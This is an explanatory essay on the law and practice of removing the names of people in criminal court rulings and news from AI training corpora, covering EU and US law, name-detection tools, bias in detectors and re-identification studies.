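Newspapers can print the names of convicted people because Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to exempt journalism from parts of the regulation where this is necessary for free expression. The exemption also covers academic, artistic and literary expression. In *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (July 2026), a case about Lexbase, the Swedish service that sells searches of criminal judgments, the CJEU limited who can use the exemption.

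A Swedish court had convicted the claimant in January 2011, and the judgment stayed on Lexbase until February 2024. He had asked the company to erase his data, but it did so only later, under its own storage policy. He sued for 300,000 kronor, about €26,000. Lexbase held a certificate that gives databases constitutional protection in Sweden. This protection displaced the GDPR, so he could rely only on defamation law.

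The CJEU ruled that Sweden may not do this. A member state can make exemptions only for the kinds of expression that Article 85 lists, and it can't take away a person's right to complain to a regulator, sue or claim compensation under the GDPR. To count as journalism, processing must aim to inform the public, follow the profession's ethical rules, and involve fact-checking and either editing or at least applying an editorial policy. Processing can still count as journalism if the publisher charges for access. Selling unedited judgments to anyone does not appear to qualify, although the Swedish court must verify the facts. The CJEU did not decide whether Lexbase complies with Article 10, and it left the claim for damages to the Swedish court.

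Although the case was not about AI, a training pipeline would have difficulty meeting the same test. It collects pages in bulk without checking whether they are true, follows no press code, and filters out badly written pages, which falls well short of an editorial policy. A developer who copies the newspaper article about Marrowby's theft therefore probably can't rely on the exemption, even though the newspaper probably can. A publisher that trains a research tool for its own reporters has a better case, because the CJEU accepted that the exemption could cover documents intended exclusively for journalism.

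### Requests for erasure

Under Article 17, people can have their data erased on certain grounds, such as that it is no longer needed or was processed unlawfully. Because there are exceptions for free expression and legal duties, even someone who was never convicted may be refused. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 155* describes a case about a police officer whose personnel file recorded that the officer had been a suspect in a suspended investigation. The CJEU left the national court to decide whether the employer could lawfully keep that record. An AI company has no comparable duty to keep a record of Marrowby's theft.

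Erasing her ruling from a stored corpus is straightforward, but it is much harder to erase what a model has learned from it. Nolte and colleagues argue that the right extends to personal data in a model's weights, but they acknowledge that retraining is often not possible, since the energy alone can cost several million dollars. They also tried editing GPT-J 6B, an older open model, to give the US president's surname as "Macron" instead of "Trump". The edit worked for the original wording, but the model still answered "Trump" when the question was worded differently.

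A developer ordered to erase a conviction from a model might therefore be unable to prove that it had done so. The Irish regulator has not yet decided the Holmen complaint, which includes a request for such an order. Replacing the name before training would leave the developer with much less to erase.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

European regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that it does not. As Nolte and colleagues summarize the argument, training turns text into abstract mathematical representations, and the model learns only how tokens relate to one another. Denmark's regulator took a similar view and compared models to statistical reports, which are not personal data if they contain only aggregate results. On this view, the GDPR still governs the collection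 of the corpus and a chatbot's answers, but nobody can demand changes to the weights.

Nolte and colleagues make four replies:

- The GDPR applies to personal data in any format, including a JPEG or MP3 file that nobody can read directly.
- A user can type a person's name into a model and get information about that person, which a statistical report does not allow.
- Information can be personal data even if it is partly wrong.
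- Their edit to GPT-J 6B shows that the weights store specific facts about people.

The reply about typing in a name is the hardest for Hamburg to answer, but it does not show that a model contains personal data about everyone in its corpus. The edited fact concerned the US president, about whom the training data contained an enormous amount of text. If no reasonable prompt makes a model output information about Marrowby's theft, it is hard to see in what sense the model contains data about her.

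The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a position between the two. In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) said that regulators should decide case by case, because models trained on personal data cannot be considered anonymous in all cases. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely (the Opinion's word is "insignificant"):

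1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment must cover all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Velli (2024) notes that the developer has to supply the evidence. Nolte and colleagues read the Opinion as implying that most models are personal data, a reading that goes further than its wording. The Opinion guides national regulators, but a court could take a different view.

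A general-purpose chatbot almost certainly fails this test, since such models readily output facts about Nobel laureates and politicians. Replacing names in criminal justice text would not change that result, but it could let a narrow model trained only on pseudonymized rulings pass, if nobody could identify the people from the remaining details.

If a model's weights contain personal data, hosting the model, downloading it or sharing it with another company is also processing and needs a legal basis under the GDPR. If the weights contain data about criminal convictions, Article 10 applies as well. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

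### When pseudonymized data is still personal

The leading case on pseudonymized data is the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's failure. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte never received the database that linked the codes to the names, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would get their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, reprimanded the SRB.

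A lower court annulled the reprimand, but the CJEU overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymized data is not automatically personal data "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. Whether the data is personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. The same text can therefore be personal data for the SRB, which has the key, but not for Deloitte. The SRB still had its own duties. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that the duty to inform people applies when an organization collects their data, before anyone replaces the names.

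A developer's position usually differs from Deloitte's, because Deloitte had no way to look up who had written a comment. Someone with a pseudonymized copy of Marrowby's ruling can paste an unusual sentence from it into a search engine and may find the original on the court's website, with her name in it. A developer that replaces the names in-house doesn't have to search, because it has already downloaded the original.

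The comparison is closer for rulings that a court pseudonymizes before publishing, as German courts do. The court keeps the names in its own files, much as the SRB kept its database. But a newspaper may have reported the same case with the defendant's full name.

### What the Digital Omnibus might change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its changes to the AI Act are already in force, but its changes to the GDPR are not. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. They cannot begin negotiating the final text until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

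*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the two changes that matter most for court text. The first is a new Article 88bis, which would make explicit that a developer may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating AI. People would keep their right to object.

Cornelißen and noyb disagree about how much this would change. In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), noyb argues that the law would assume that a company's interest prevails. It adds that the safeguards in the text already apply to all processing. Cornelißen thinks the developer would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, because that weighing is part of legitimate interest. Either way, Article 88bis concerns the legal basis under Article 6. Neither mentions a change to Article 10, so a developer would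 probably still need separate authorization to process convictions.

The Council would also allow especially sensitive data, such as health data, that ends up in a corpus incidentally. A developer who finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The GDPR deals with convictions separately from these sensitive categories, so the exception doesn't clearly cover them. Criminal rulings also contain health data, for example about a victim's injuries, but a developer who deliberately crawls a criminal court's website would struggle to argue that the data got into the corpus incidentally.

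The second change would write a version of the SRB ruling into the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data. Instead, a new Article 25a would state that pseudonymized data is not personal data for a third party who cannot identify the person. If that party passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR applies again. This would help a company that buys pseudonymized rulings and keeps them to itself, but it would help much less with an open corpus that anyone, including Marrowby's former colleagues, can download.

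Developers should not rely on either change yet. In April a Council draft rejected the clause on AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the clause was back by October.

### American law protects the person who repeats a record

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 10, and its Constitution would make one difficult to enforce against publishers. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), a reporter in Georgia learned the name of a murdered 17-year-old rape victim from charging documents that a court clerk showed him. His station broadcast the name, and her father sued for invasion of privacy. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for accurately publishing a name from court records open to the public. To protect privacy, a state has to keep the information out of those records.

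*Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979) extended this protection beyond court records. West Virginia had made it a crime for a newspaper to name a child accused of an offence without a court's permission. Two newspapers named a 14-year-old accused of shooting a classmate, after their reporters learned his name from witnesses, police and a prosecutor. The Court ruled that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance, unless the punishment serves a state interest "of the highest order". Protecting the boy's anonymity did not justify punishing the newspapers, partly because the law applied only to newspapers.

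State sealing and expungement laws usually bind only government record-keepers. In *Martin v. Hearst Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court held that old news reports of an arrest did not become false when Connecticut erased the record, even though state law then treated the person as never having been arrested. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's mention of Marrowby's theft after the expungement would still be true, and she could not win a defamation case over it.

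State privacy laws give her little help either. California's law, for instance, excludes information that the government has lawfully made public. But the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell background checks to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. A developer that sold a model for screening job applicants might come under that law, but the maker of a general chatbot probably would not.

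The Supreme Court decided *Cox* and *Smith* in favor of people who published information, but training a model is not obviously publishing. A developer would argue that it gathers information in order to produce speech, as a reporter does. A state defending a restriction could answer that copying millions of rulings into a commercial product is conduct the state may regulate. Neither case settles this, but they make it unlikely that a state could punish a developer merely because its chatbot accurately repeated a public court record.

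### What replacing the names would settle

The table shows how these rules apply to Marrowby's ruling, assuming that the court lawfully published it with her name in it and that the original is still online.

| What the developer does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the ruling | Article 10 applies | Generally allowed |
| Replaces her name | Still processing, but also a safeguard | Voluntary |
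| Trains on the altered text | GDPR probably still applies, because the developer can identify her | Generally allowed |
| Publishes the altered corpus | Depends on whether recipients can identify her, and many could | Generally allowed |
| Lets its chatbot find the original through a web search | GDPR applies to the answer | Generally allowed if the answer is accurate |

In Europe, pseudonymization improves a developer's legal position, but the GDPR still applies, and the developer still needs the authorization that Article 10 requires for collecting criminal rulings. Pseudonymization helps with the balancing test for legitimate interest because the developer uses less information about each person and the model is less likely to reveal a conviction. To make this argument to a regulator, the developer needs evidence, such as the name detector's measured detection rate on court text and the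 finished model's answers to questions about people in the corpus.

In the United States, a developer who leaves Marrowby's true conviction in the corpus probably breaks no law, so the reasons for replacing her name are mainly ethical and commercial. Replacing her name can itself create a legal risk. *Cox* and *Smith* protect truthful statements, but if a surrogate name leads the model to accuse a real Hannah Corvill, the statement is false, and the developer's own software created it. The GDPR's accuracy requirement raises a similar problem in Europe. Labels avoid this risk under both systems.

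## Finding and replacing the names

Once a developer has chosen a naming rule, applying it to a corpus takes six steps:

1. Select the documents about crimes.
2. Detect the names in them.
3. Work out each person's role in the case.
4. Apply the naming rule to each person.
5. Replace the names consistently.
6. Check a sample of the results.

Later steps can't fix every earlier mistake. If the first step misses the newspaper article about Tessa Marrowby, her name will stay in it even if the name detector is perfect.

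### Selecting the documents

Changing only criminal justice text requires a selector, a classifier that estimates whether a document is about a crime. A developer could skip this step and run a name detector on the whole corpus, which is how OpenAI describes its own masking. That takes more computation and also masks the names of private people in wedding announcements and football reports.

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents and 1% of them are about crimes. The selector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

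| | About a crime | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 million | 99 million |
| Not flagged | 10 million | 9,801 million |

Only 90 million of the 189 million flagged documents (roughly 48%) are about crimes. Documents on other subjects outnumber the crime documents 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces 99 million errors.

An imprecise selector is much more tolerable for replacing names than for filtering. If the pipeline drops flagged documents, it loses 99 million that had nothing to do with crime. If it replaces names instead, a wrongly flagged history of a village choir loses only the singers' names.

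A second, slower classifier could recheck the flagged documents. If it kept 95% of the crime documents and wrongly passed 10% of the others, 85.5 million crime documents and 9.9 million others would remain, so about 90% of the selection would be crime documents. But it would also miss another 4.5 million crime documents, which makes it a bad choice if the aim is to protect people.

The 10 million missed documents matter more to the people named than the documents flagged by mistake. Some are easy to recover because courts publish their rulings on known websites, so a list of web addresses can find them without a classifier. News articles are harder to find this way, and they are also the ones other websites copy.

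### How many names a detector leaves

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court handles about 7,000 cases a year. Its staff anonymize rulings with a program called Anom2, which suggests terms to hide. In *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings*, Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues (2023) built a better detector for Anom2 from 119,156 rulings, using the staff's past redactions as the correct answers. A model first trained on Swiss legal text found 92.6% of what the staff had hidden, compared with 83.8% for a general multilingual model.

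At a detection rate of 93%, a ruling with 60 name mentions keeps about four of them (60 × 0.07 = 4.2). If misses were independent, only about 1% of such rulings (0.93 to the power of 60) would have no names left.

The obvious remedy for missed names is to replace every occurrence of a name once the detector has found it anywhere in the document. If Marrowby's name appears 12 times, it remains only if the detector misses all 12, which would practically never happen if the misses were independent.

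In practice the gain was much smaller. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced each detected term throughout the ruling, the better model's detection rate rose only from 92.6% to 94.9%, which would still miss about three of the 60 mentions. Misses are evidently not independent. A detector that fails on an unusual surname probably fails on it everywhere, and a witness named only once has no other mention for it to catch. The Swiss figures also include places and companies, so the gain for people's names alone could differ.

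The remedy also replaces terms that should stay. The share of replaced terms that needed replacing fell from 92.3% to 83.1%. For example, "Zurich" must be replaced when it is part of an insurance company's name, but not when it means the city. For a pretraining corpus, these extra replacements are usually worth accepting. The names it misses will also tend to be those of people mentioned only once or twice, which a model is least likely to learn.

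### Results on criminal text

The best detection rate for names in criminal text comes from California parole hearings. Itani, Siskou and Hautli-Janisz (2024), in *Automated Anonymization of Parole Hearing Transcripts*, combined three name detectors with search patterns for prisoner numbers and spelled-out names. Their system found 98.9% of the name mentions in 100 transcripts that one of them had marked by hand. The published counts imply roughly 500 name mentions per transcript, so the system misses five or six in each. Itani and colleagues consider a final manual review essential before anyone publishes a transcript.

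South Korean courts must anonymize judgments before publishing them, but their current software is reportedly only 8% to 15% accurate. Hahm, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-DeID*, wanted to train a better detector but could not get the original judgments. They took 4,500 published criminal judgments in which letters had replaced the names, and substituted Korean names, addresses and businesses taken from public lists or generated by simple rules. Their model scored an F1 of 99.1% at deciding which tokens to hide, and 89.7% when it also had to assign the correct type from 595 options. Any developer with access to pseudonymized rulings could make training data this way. But the model was tested on judgments with filled-in names, so its scores don't show how it would handle the misspellings and odd forms in original judgments.

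The most discouraging evidence comes from police reports. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a report without names or mentions of race. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, their own program for removing these details, on 1,067 real reports from 88 American jurisdictions. They compared it with other tools, including Presidio, an open-source tool originally developed at Microsoft, and GABRIEL, OpenAI software that calls a large language model.

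| Tool | Reports with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 with GPT-4.1 | 2.1% |

OpenAI's Privacy Filter left a name in two of every three reports. This may be partly because it is designed to mask only the names of private people, while the test counted any person's name. Even so, its default settings don't reliably remove names from crime reports.

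These figures look much worse than detection rates because a single missed name counts against the whole report. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, found something similar with invented contracts, letters and medical summaries. The best existing tools left at least one name, number or other personal detail fully visible in 58% of the British documents, which contained 26 such details on average, and in 61% of the Russian ones, which contained 30. In the same benchmark, one detector found 87% of identity numbers and similar identifiers in a dataset released by its own makers but only 71% in somebody else's, so developers should test detectors on their own text.

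If bc2's result held for the 90 million crime documents the selector found, about 1.9 million would still contain a name. The 10 million it missed would then be the larger problem. With Privacy Filter's result, about 60 million would still contain a name, and improving the detector should come first.

The better tools also need more compute. bc2 uses GPT-4.1 to reproduce each report with the names removed. If the 189 million flagged documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a model would have to process 189 billion tokens and write nearly as many. Having a large model mark up a sample and then training a small detector on it would take less compute. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind.

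Another risk of rewriting is that the model may change more than the names. bc2 rejects a rewritten report if more than 10% of the characters differ, not counting the expected redactions. This check catches an invented story, but it would not catch a missing "not" before "guilty". It is safer to have the model list only the names and let ordinary code replace them.

### Deciding who is who

Most naming rules treat judges differently from defendants and witnesses, so the software should first group all mentions of the same person and then assign that person a role. If it handles each mention separately, it may replace a judge's name on page 3 but leave it in on page 9.

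The first page of a ruling usually helps software find names, because it lists the parties. Anom2 already looks for this part of a Swiss ruling. In the parole transcripts, adding the cover page's details raised the F1 score for names from 94.4% to 98.5%. News articles have no such list, so the software has to rely on phrases such as "the defendant" and "told the jury". bc2 leaves this to the language model, which replaces names with labels such as "Victim 3".

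Even people sometimes struggle to assign roles. Hahm and colleagues report that roles were often unclear in fraud judgments, where an organization may have many members and many victims. When a role is unclear, the pipeline should fall back on hiding the name.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether software could learn when to replace a name. The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions with the applicant's full name and others with initials. The researchers masked the words that referred to the applicant and trained a small language model to predict from a single paragraph whether the Board had used initials. The model reached an F1 score of about 80%. If it missed initials as often as it wrongly predicted them, it missed about one in five of the paragraphs where the Board had used initials, and about one in five of its predictions of initials was wrong.

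To find out what the classifier had learned, the researchers added a sentence to short biographies unrelated to immigration. Mentioning asylum or torture made the classifier more likely to recommend a pseudonym, while mentioning a criminal offence made it less likely to. This matches federal regulations, which protect asylum applications but allow disclosure when there is a criminal proceeding. A pipeline that used this classifier on Marrowby's ruling might therefore treat her conviction as a reason to name her.

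In a second experiment, the researchers used about 500 paragraphs from American court opinions in which someone appears as "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". They used two language models to compare how well that pseudonym and 100 randomly chosen ordinary names fitted each paragraph. The model trained on Pile of Law favored the pseudonym by about three points more than a standard model did. It also favored "Jane Doe" slightly too often in other text, but some of the difference between the models remained after the researchers allowed for that.

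Such classifiers could supplement a fixed rule, for instance by flagging a sexual assault case in which the rule would leave an adult's name in the text. They should not be able to restore names the rule would replace, because they reproduce what courts did, including practices the developer has decided not to follow.

### Whose names the detector misses

Detectors miss some names more often than others. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) put first names into 32 sentences from customer service messages and counted how often three tools missed them. For the comparison below, they chose names that were about equally common in the United States.

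| Tool | Asian and Pacific Islander names missed | White names missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Google | 51.2% | 18.6% |
| Presidio | 29.2% | 25.8% |

All three tools did better on the full names of members of Congress, but Google's still missed 12.1% of Asian and Pacific Islander members' names and 9.7% of black members' names, compared with 6.7% of white members' names. The companies have probably changed their services since 2022, so these exact figures may be out of date.

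*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) used much longer texts, inserting names into 100 hospital discharge notes and testing nine tools on 116,160 mentions. Detection rates ranged from 63% to 97%. On average, the tools were better at finding rare names associated with white people than more common names associated with Asian people. The names that were hardest to find were often ordinary words or places as well, such as the first names "An" and "Cleveland". But when the researchers compared only names with a second meaning, most of the gaps between groups remained.

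In a corpus of crime reports, these gaps would leave more Asian and black defendants named than white ones. Employers in Devah Pager's experiment penalized black applicants most heavily for a criminal record, so the gaps would partly affect people with the most to lose from being named.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a remedy by retraining two detectors on medical text filled with names from many groups. One detector's rate rose from 62% to 95%, and the other's from 95% to 98%, with a much smaller gap between racial groups. Retraining the second detector on the same text with only popular names lowered its rate to 87%. For criminal justice text, a developer could fill pseudonymized rulings with a wide range of names, much as Hahm and colleagues did with Korean ones.

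Grammar can also change the form in which a name appears. Russian surnames take different endings depending on their role in the sentence, and Korean attaches particles directly to names. Software that searches only for the exact form it first detected will miss the others.

### Labels or surrogate names

Choosing a surrogate name is harder than substituting a label such as "Defendant A", which requires only a role and a letter. *Towards shared standards for pseudonymization of research data* (Volodina, Dobnik and colleagues, 2025) describes generating replacements as the most challenging and least explored step of automatic pseudonymization. A name suggests a person's age, gender and background, so a poor choice can produce a sentence like the paper's example, "My grandma Karl is 27 years old".

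Deciding whether a surrogate should match the ethnic background suggested by the original name is especially awkward in crime reports. If it does match, the corpus keeps whatever link it had between certain groups' names and crime. Picking surrogates at random from the whole population breaks that link but produces defendants whose names don't fit their biographies.

The main argument for surrogates is that they hide real names that the detector missed. *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization* (Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this idea, known as "hiding in plain sight". Anyone can spot four real names left among 56 labels, but a reader can't easily pick them out from among 56 invented names.

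This protects people from someone who reads the corpus, but much less from someone who questions the model, because that person already has a name in mind. If the name "Marrowby" remains beside the word "theft", the model is trained on the same evidence about her, whatever has replaced the other names.

The main argument against surrogates is that they may belong to real people. Itani and colleagues rejected invented names for this reason. The size of the risk depends on how common the name is. If first names and surnames were independent, the expected number of people with a full name would be

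population × share with the first name × share with the surname.

In a country of 300 million, if one person in 1,000 has a particular first name and one in 10,000 has a particular surname, about 30 people would have both. If the shares were one in 10,000 and one in 30,000, about one person would. A name that belongs to only one person is probably the worst outcome, because an employer who typed it into the model would have good reason to think the answer was about that person. When thousands of people share a name, a false accusation is harder to pin on any one of them, and the training data contains many other texts with that name.

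Realistic surrogates should therefore be either very common names or names that nobody has. Developers can make unused names from random syllables, as the EU's Court of Justice does for case names, and check the results against census lists. Searching only the corpus is not enough, because a real Hannah Corvill may never have appeared online.

Letting a language model choose replacements can make the problem worse. Madaan and colleagues obtained the most natural text by drawing replacements from 135,000 phrases that each occur more than 500 times on Wikipedia. Any full personal name that common probably belongs to someone famous, so a defendant could be given a famous person's name. The method works well for dates and places, but a developer should remove personal names from the list before using it to replace defendants' names.

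Labels are therefore the better default for anyone accused of a crime. But the court reporter's case suggests that an invented name that nobody has is reasonable when the only real name left in the text would be a judge's or reporter's. How much labels reduce the quality of the trained model is a separate question.

### Consistency within a document and across the corpus

The parole anonymizer numbers each part of a name separately to stay consistent within a document. "John Doe" becomes "Person 1 Person 2", and a later "Mr. Doe" becomes "Mr. Person 2". This works well for hearings in which the officials often use only a prisoner's surname. It fails if a name is misspelled in the transcript, because the software then treats the misspelling as a new person.

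Consistency across the whole corpus would mean that Tessa Marrowby became the same invented person in the ruling, the article and every other document. The model could then learn that the trial and the appeal belonged together. But the disadvantages are greater:

- The software would have to know whether two documents mean the same Tessa Marrowby. If it merged the thief with the teacher of the same name, it would combine their biographies.
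- Everything about one person would stay connected, which makes re-identification easier.
- The developer would need a table linking real names to replacements, and that table would itself be a searchable list of people in criminal cases.

A sensible compromise is to use the same replacement for each person throughout a case. bc2 keeps a list of the people whose names it has already replaced and gives that list to the language model with the next document about the same incident. A training pipeline could do this for documents with the same case number and delete the list afterwards.

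Replacing names independently in each document has a weakness too. If the 12 copies of the newspaper article each get different replacements, someone could compare them, and a name missed in one copy would reveal the person in all of them. Volodina and colleagues warn of a similar risk in releasing several pseudonymized versions of one text. Removing duplicates before replacing names reduces this risk.

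### Nicknames, relatives and case names

A ruling may call Marrowby "Tess" when it quotes a colleague, and a news report may use only her initials. Detectors often miss such forms. *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for many kinds of personal information, reports that Presidio found 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones, while detectors based on large language models did better on partial mentions. Deußer and colleagues describe software for student discussions that starts from a class list and searches for nicknames and misspellings of the names on it. Software for rulings could start from the list of parties in the same way.

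Relatives' names can also reveal a person whose name has been hidden. If the pipeline hides Marrowby but leaves her mother, Joan Marrowby, in the text as a witness, readers still have the surname and the relationship. Hiding the names of every private person in the case solves this. If the pipeline uses surrogates, it should give mother and daughter the same invented surname, or the model will learn confusing names for the family.

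Replacing a surname everywhere can also change the names of other people who share it. If the defendant and the judge are both called Grant, the software will replace the judge's name too. A careless search may even change the verb "Grant" at the start of a sentence. The software should match whole words and capital letters, and leave a mention unchanged if it has reliably linked that mention to someone the rule allows it to name.

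Case names used as citations are the hardest to handle, because each is both a person's name and a legal reference. If 300 later judgments cite "State v. Marrowby", leaving the name in place adds to the risk for Marrowby. But replacing it separately in each judgment would produce 300 different case names, and the model could not learn that they all refer to one decision.

Most citations also give a volume and page number or a case number. The pipeline could keep these numbers and replace the party's name with a label, so that the reference still works. But lawyers know famous precedents by name, and a model that didn't would be less useful to them. The developer could keep the names of cases on a fixed list of famous precedents, leaving out any named after a victim or a child. The software must recognize citations before it replaces names throughout the document. Otherwise, replacing the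 name of a defendant called Smith would also change the name of every cited case that involved another Smith.

Names also appear outside the main text. A page's URL may end in "marrowby-fined-for-theft", and the headline may be stored in a separate field. If either is used in training, the pipeline has to replace the names there too.

### Checking a sample

Walia and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a more capable model than the one in bc2, search the redacted reports for anything bc2 had missed. People then labeled a small random sample, and the researchers used those labels to correct for GPT-5.5's errors when estimating how much bc2 had missed. Developers could use the same method on a corpus. The human labels are essential because two language models may miss the same names.

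Checking also improved the program. The first version of bc2 left a name in 11.1% of reports, compared with 2.1% after the researchers corrected the errors they found. The 2.1% figure is probably somewhat too low, because they tested the corrected version on the same reports. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of the reports that bc2 processed in 2025, but they could count only the failures that somebody noticed.

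The sample doesn't have to be very large. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen rulings and find no remaining names, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the rulings still contain one. They should check news articles separately from rulings, because a good average could hide a poor result for either. To find out whether some groups are less well protected than others, the developer also needs separate detection rates for each group's names, which usually means inserting test names into real documents.

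Reviewers should also check the documents the selector didn't flag. In the example at the start, 10 million of the roughly 9.8 billion unflagged documents are about crimes, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of these. It is more efficient to search the unflagged documents for words such as "convicted" and "sentenced" and sample from the results. This won't reveal every kind of error, but it should show whether the selector regularly misses short local reports like the one about Marrowby.

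## Testing whether the people can still be identified

Suppose the name detector works perfectly and replaces Tessa Marrowby's name in the ruling with "Defendant A". The ruling still gives her age, her job and the year of the theft, so someone may be able to work out who she is. Researchers have tested how often people can be identified this way, first using law students and simple programs, and more recently using language models that search the web.

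### Why a text without a name can point to one person

Every detail in a text shrinks the group of people it could describe. If Marrowby's ruling mentions a 23-year-old woman who works in a pharmacy in a town of 20,000 people, roughly 120 people there share her age and sex, and perhaps one or two of those work in a pharmacy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that ZIP code, sex and date of birth single out 87% of Americans.

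People in court rulings are especially easy to identify because rulings describe rare events in detail, and newspapers may have reported the same events. Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, give the example of an unnamed athlete who came fifth at a particular tournament, whom anyone could identify by looking up the results.

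In slides about a German project to anonymize rulings automatically, Evert (2025) lists three sources of risk: names the software missed, quasi-identifiers it left in place, and replacements that give something away, such as initials. Developers can estimate how many names their software misses by checking a sample. The risk from quasi-identifiers is much harder to measure, and Evert calls controlled experiments "almost impossible". Part of the difficulty, according to Deuber and colleagues, is that nobody can identify the people in an invented ruling, because no newspaper has written about them, and researchers who use a real ruling usually have no access to the original to check an answer.

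### Three ways to connect a name with a ruling

Most studies test whether someone who has a text without names can work out whom it describes. A training pipeline also has to deal with two other possibilities.

| Who or what makes the connection | Starts from | Arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| A searcher | The ruling about "Defendant A", and the web | Marrowby's name |
| A model | The same ruling and a page that names Marrowby, both in its corpus | Her name together with details from the ruling |
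| A chatbot user | Marrowby's name | The theft |

An employer checking an applicant is a chatbot user in this sense, while a neighbor who reads the ruling and wonders whether it is about the woman next door is a searcher. Nearly all experiments on court text concern searchers.

### Swiss drug prices and German law students

In a 2019 Swiss linkage study, Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter tried to identify the drug companies that had challenged official price decisions before the Federal Supreme Court between 2000 and 2018, and the medicines involved. The published rulings hid both. They collected 122,218 of the court's decisions, added material from another court and the public health office, and looked for matching details with an algorithm and by hand. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, they identified the companies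 and medicines in 84% of the judgments they studied, in less than an hour. Deuber and colleagues instead describe the limit as one hour per decision.

The hidden parties in that study were companies, and the public health office's data contained the details needed to match them. Switzerland has no comparable public list of people fined for theft, although Sweden's commercial databases of criminal judgments are close to such a list.

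Later Swiss attempts at re-identification had mixed results. Kettiger (2022), in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*, reports that researchers could identify some of the companies in disputes over public contracts. A student project matched investigators' reports on rail, ship and aircraft accidents to rulings but identified no person. From these early results, Kettiger concluded that nobody could build a general re-identification tool at reasonable cost, but that attempts in narrow fields could partly succeed. Case numbers and register numbers had helped with re-identification, so a pipeline should delete a ruling's own case number after using it to group documents from the same case.

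The German experiment also covered people's names. Deuber and colleagues gave 54 law students a selection from 50 published civil and criminal court decisions, in which the courts had hidden 484 names, places, dates and other details. The students had up to 35 minutes per decision and could use any free source on the internet. They reported with some confidence that they had recovered 184 of the hidden details, and the researchers confirmed 120, about a quarter of the 484.

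Several students worked on each decision, so there were 1,047 attempts in all. The table shows how often an attempt led to a confirmed answer.

| What the court put in place of the original | Attempts | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Real initials or another part of the original | 282 | 42% |
| A label beside part of the original, such as "Company1 Inc." | 52 | 38% |
| Neutral characters that keep some of the original's form | 126 | 26% |
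| A label alone, such as "City1" | 87 | 23% |
| Neutral characters alone, such as "XXX" | 277 | 14% |
| "The claimant", written that way from the start | 223 | 14% |

Replacements that keep part of the original clearly give the weakest protection. The smaller differences between methods are less reliable, because courts used different methods for different kinds of detail. Deuber and colleagues recommend neutral characters over labels for automatic anonymization, partly because software can easily pick the wrong label. For training data, labels such as "Witness 1" still seem better, because they distinguish the people in a case.

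The researchers confirmed 63 of the students' 357 attempts (18%) to recover the name of a person rather than a company. The share of defendants a searcher could find may differ from 18%, because the people included lawyers, witnesses and experts, several students could find the same person, and the students chose which names to try.

About half of the reasons for confirming an answer were details in the decision that fitted only one person, place or company. Courts' mistakes also contributed, as when a court missed one mention of a name it was hiding, or a lower court had hidden different details of the same case. A pipeline that processes Marrowby's trial and appeal rulings separately could repeat the second mistake.

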